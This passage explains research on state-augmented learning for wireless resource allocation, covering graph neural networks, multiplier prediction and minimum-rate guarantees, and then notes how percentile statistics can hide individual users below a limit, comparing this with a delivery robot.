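*A State-Augmented Approach for Learning Optimal Resource Management Decisions in Wireless Networks* (2022) uses a graph neural network, which represents users as connected points and applies the same calculations to each, so the number of parameters doesn't have to grow with the number of users. A second network predicts good starting values for the multipliers, which protects users sooner but lowers the average rate at first.

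*Fast State-Augmented Learning for Wireless Resource Allocation with Dual Variable Regression* (2025) reports that these methods eventually satisfied almost all the minimum-rate limits, with a small reduction in the total rate. The 1st and 5th percentiles of users' rates were much higher than with the baselines. For one user, the multiplier never settled, but the changing policies still met that user's minimum on average.

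Percentiles can hide the people whom individual limits should protect. If the 1st percentile is exactly at the minimum rate, 100 users in a network of 10,000 could still be below it. This may be acceptable when the harm is a slow download, but if it were a serious injury, the designer would need to know who those 100 people were and how far each was over their limit.

Wireless networks also avoid some of the difficulties that a delivery robot faces. The algorithm can calculate a user's current rate directly from the transmission powers and channel states, so it doesn't need a critic to predict harm many steps ahead. All users want a faster connection, which makes it easier for one network to serve them all. By contrast, Ana may mind noise while Ben minds delays, and the robot has to learn both from experience.
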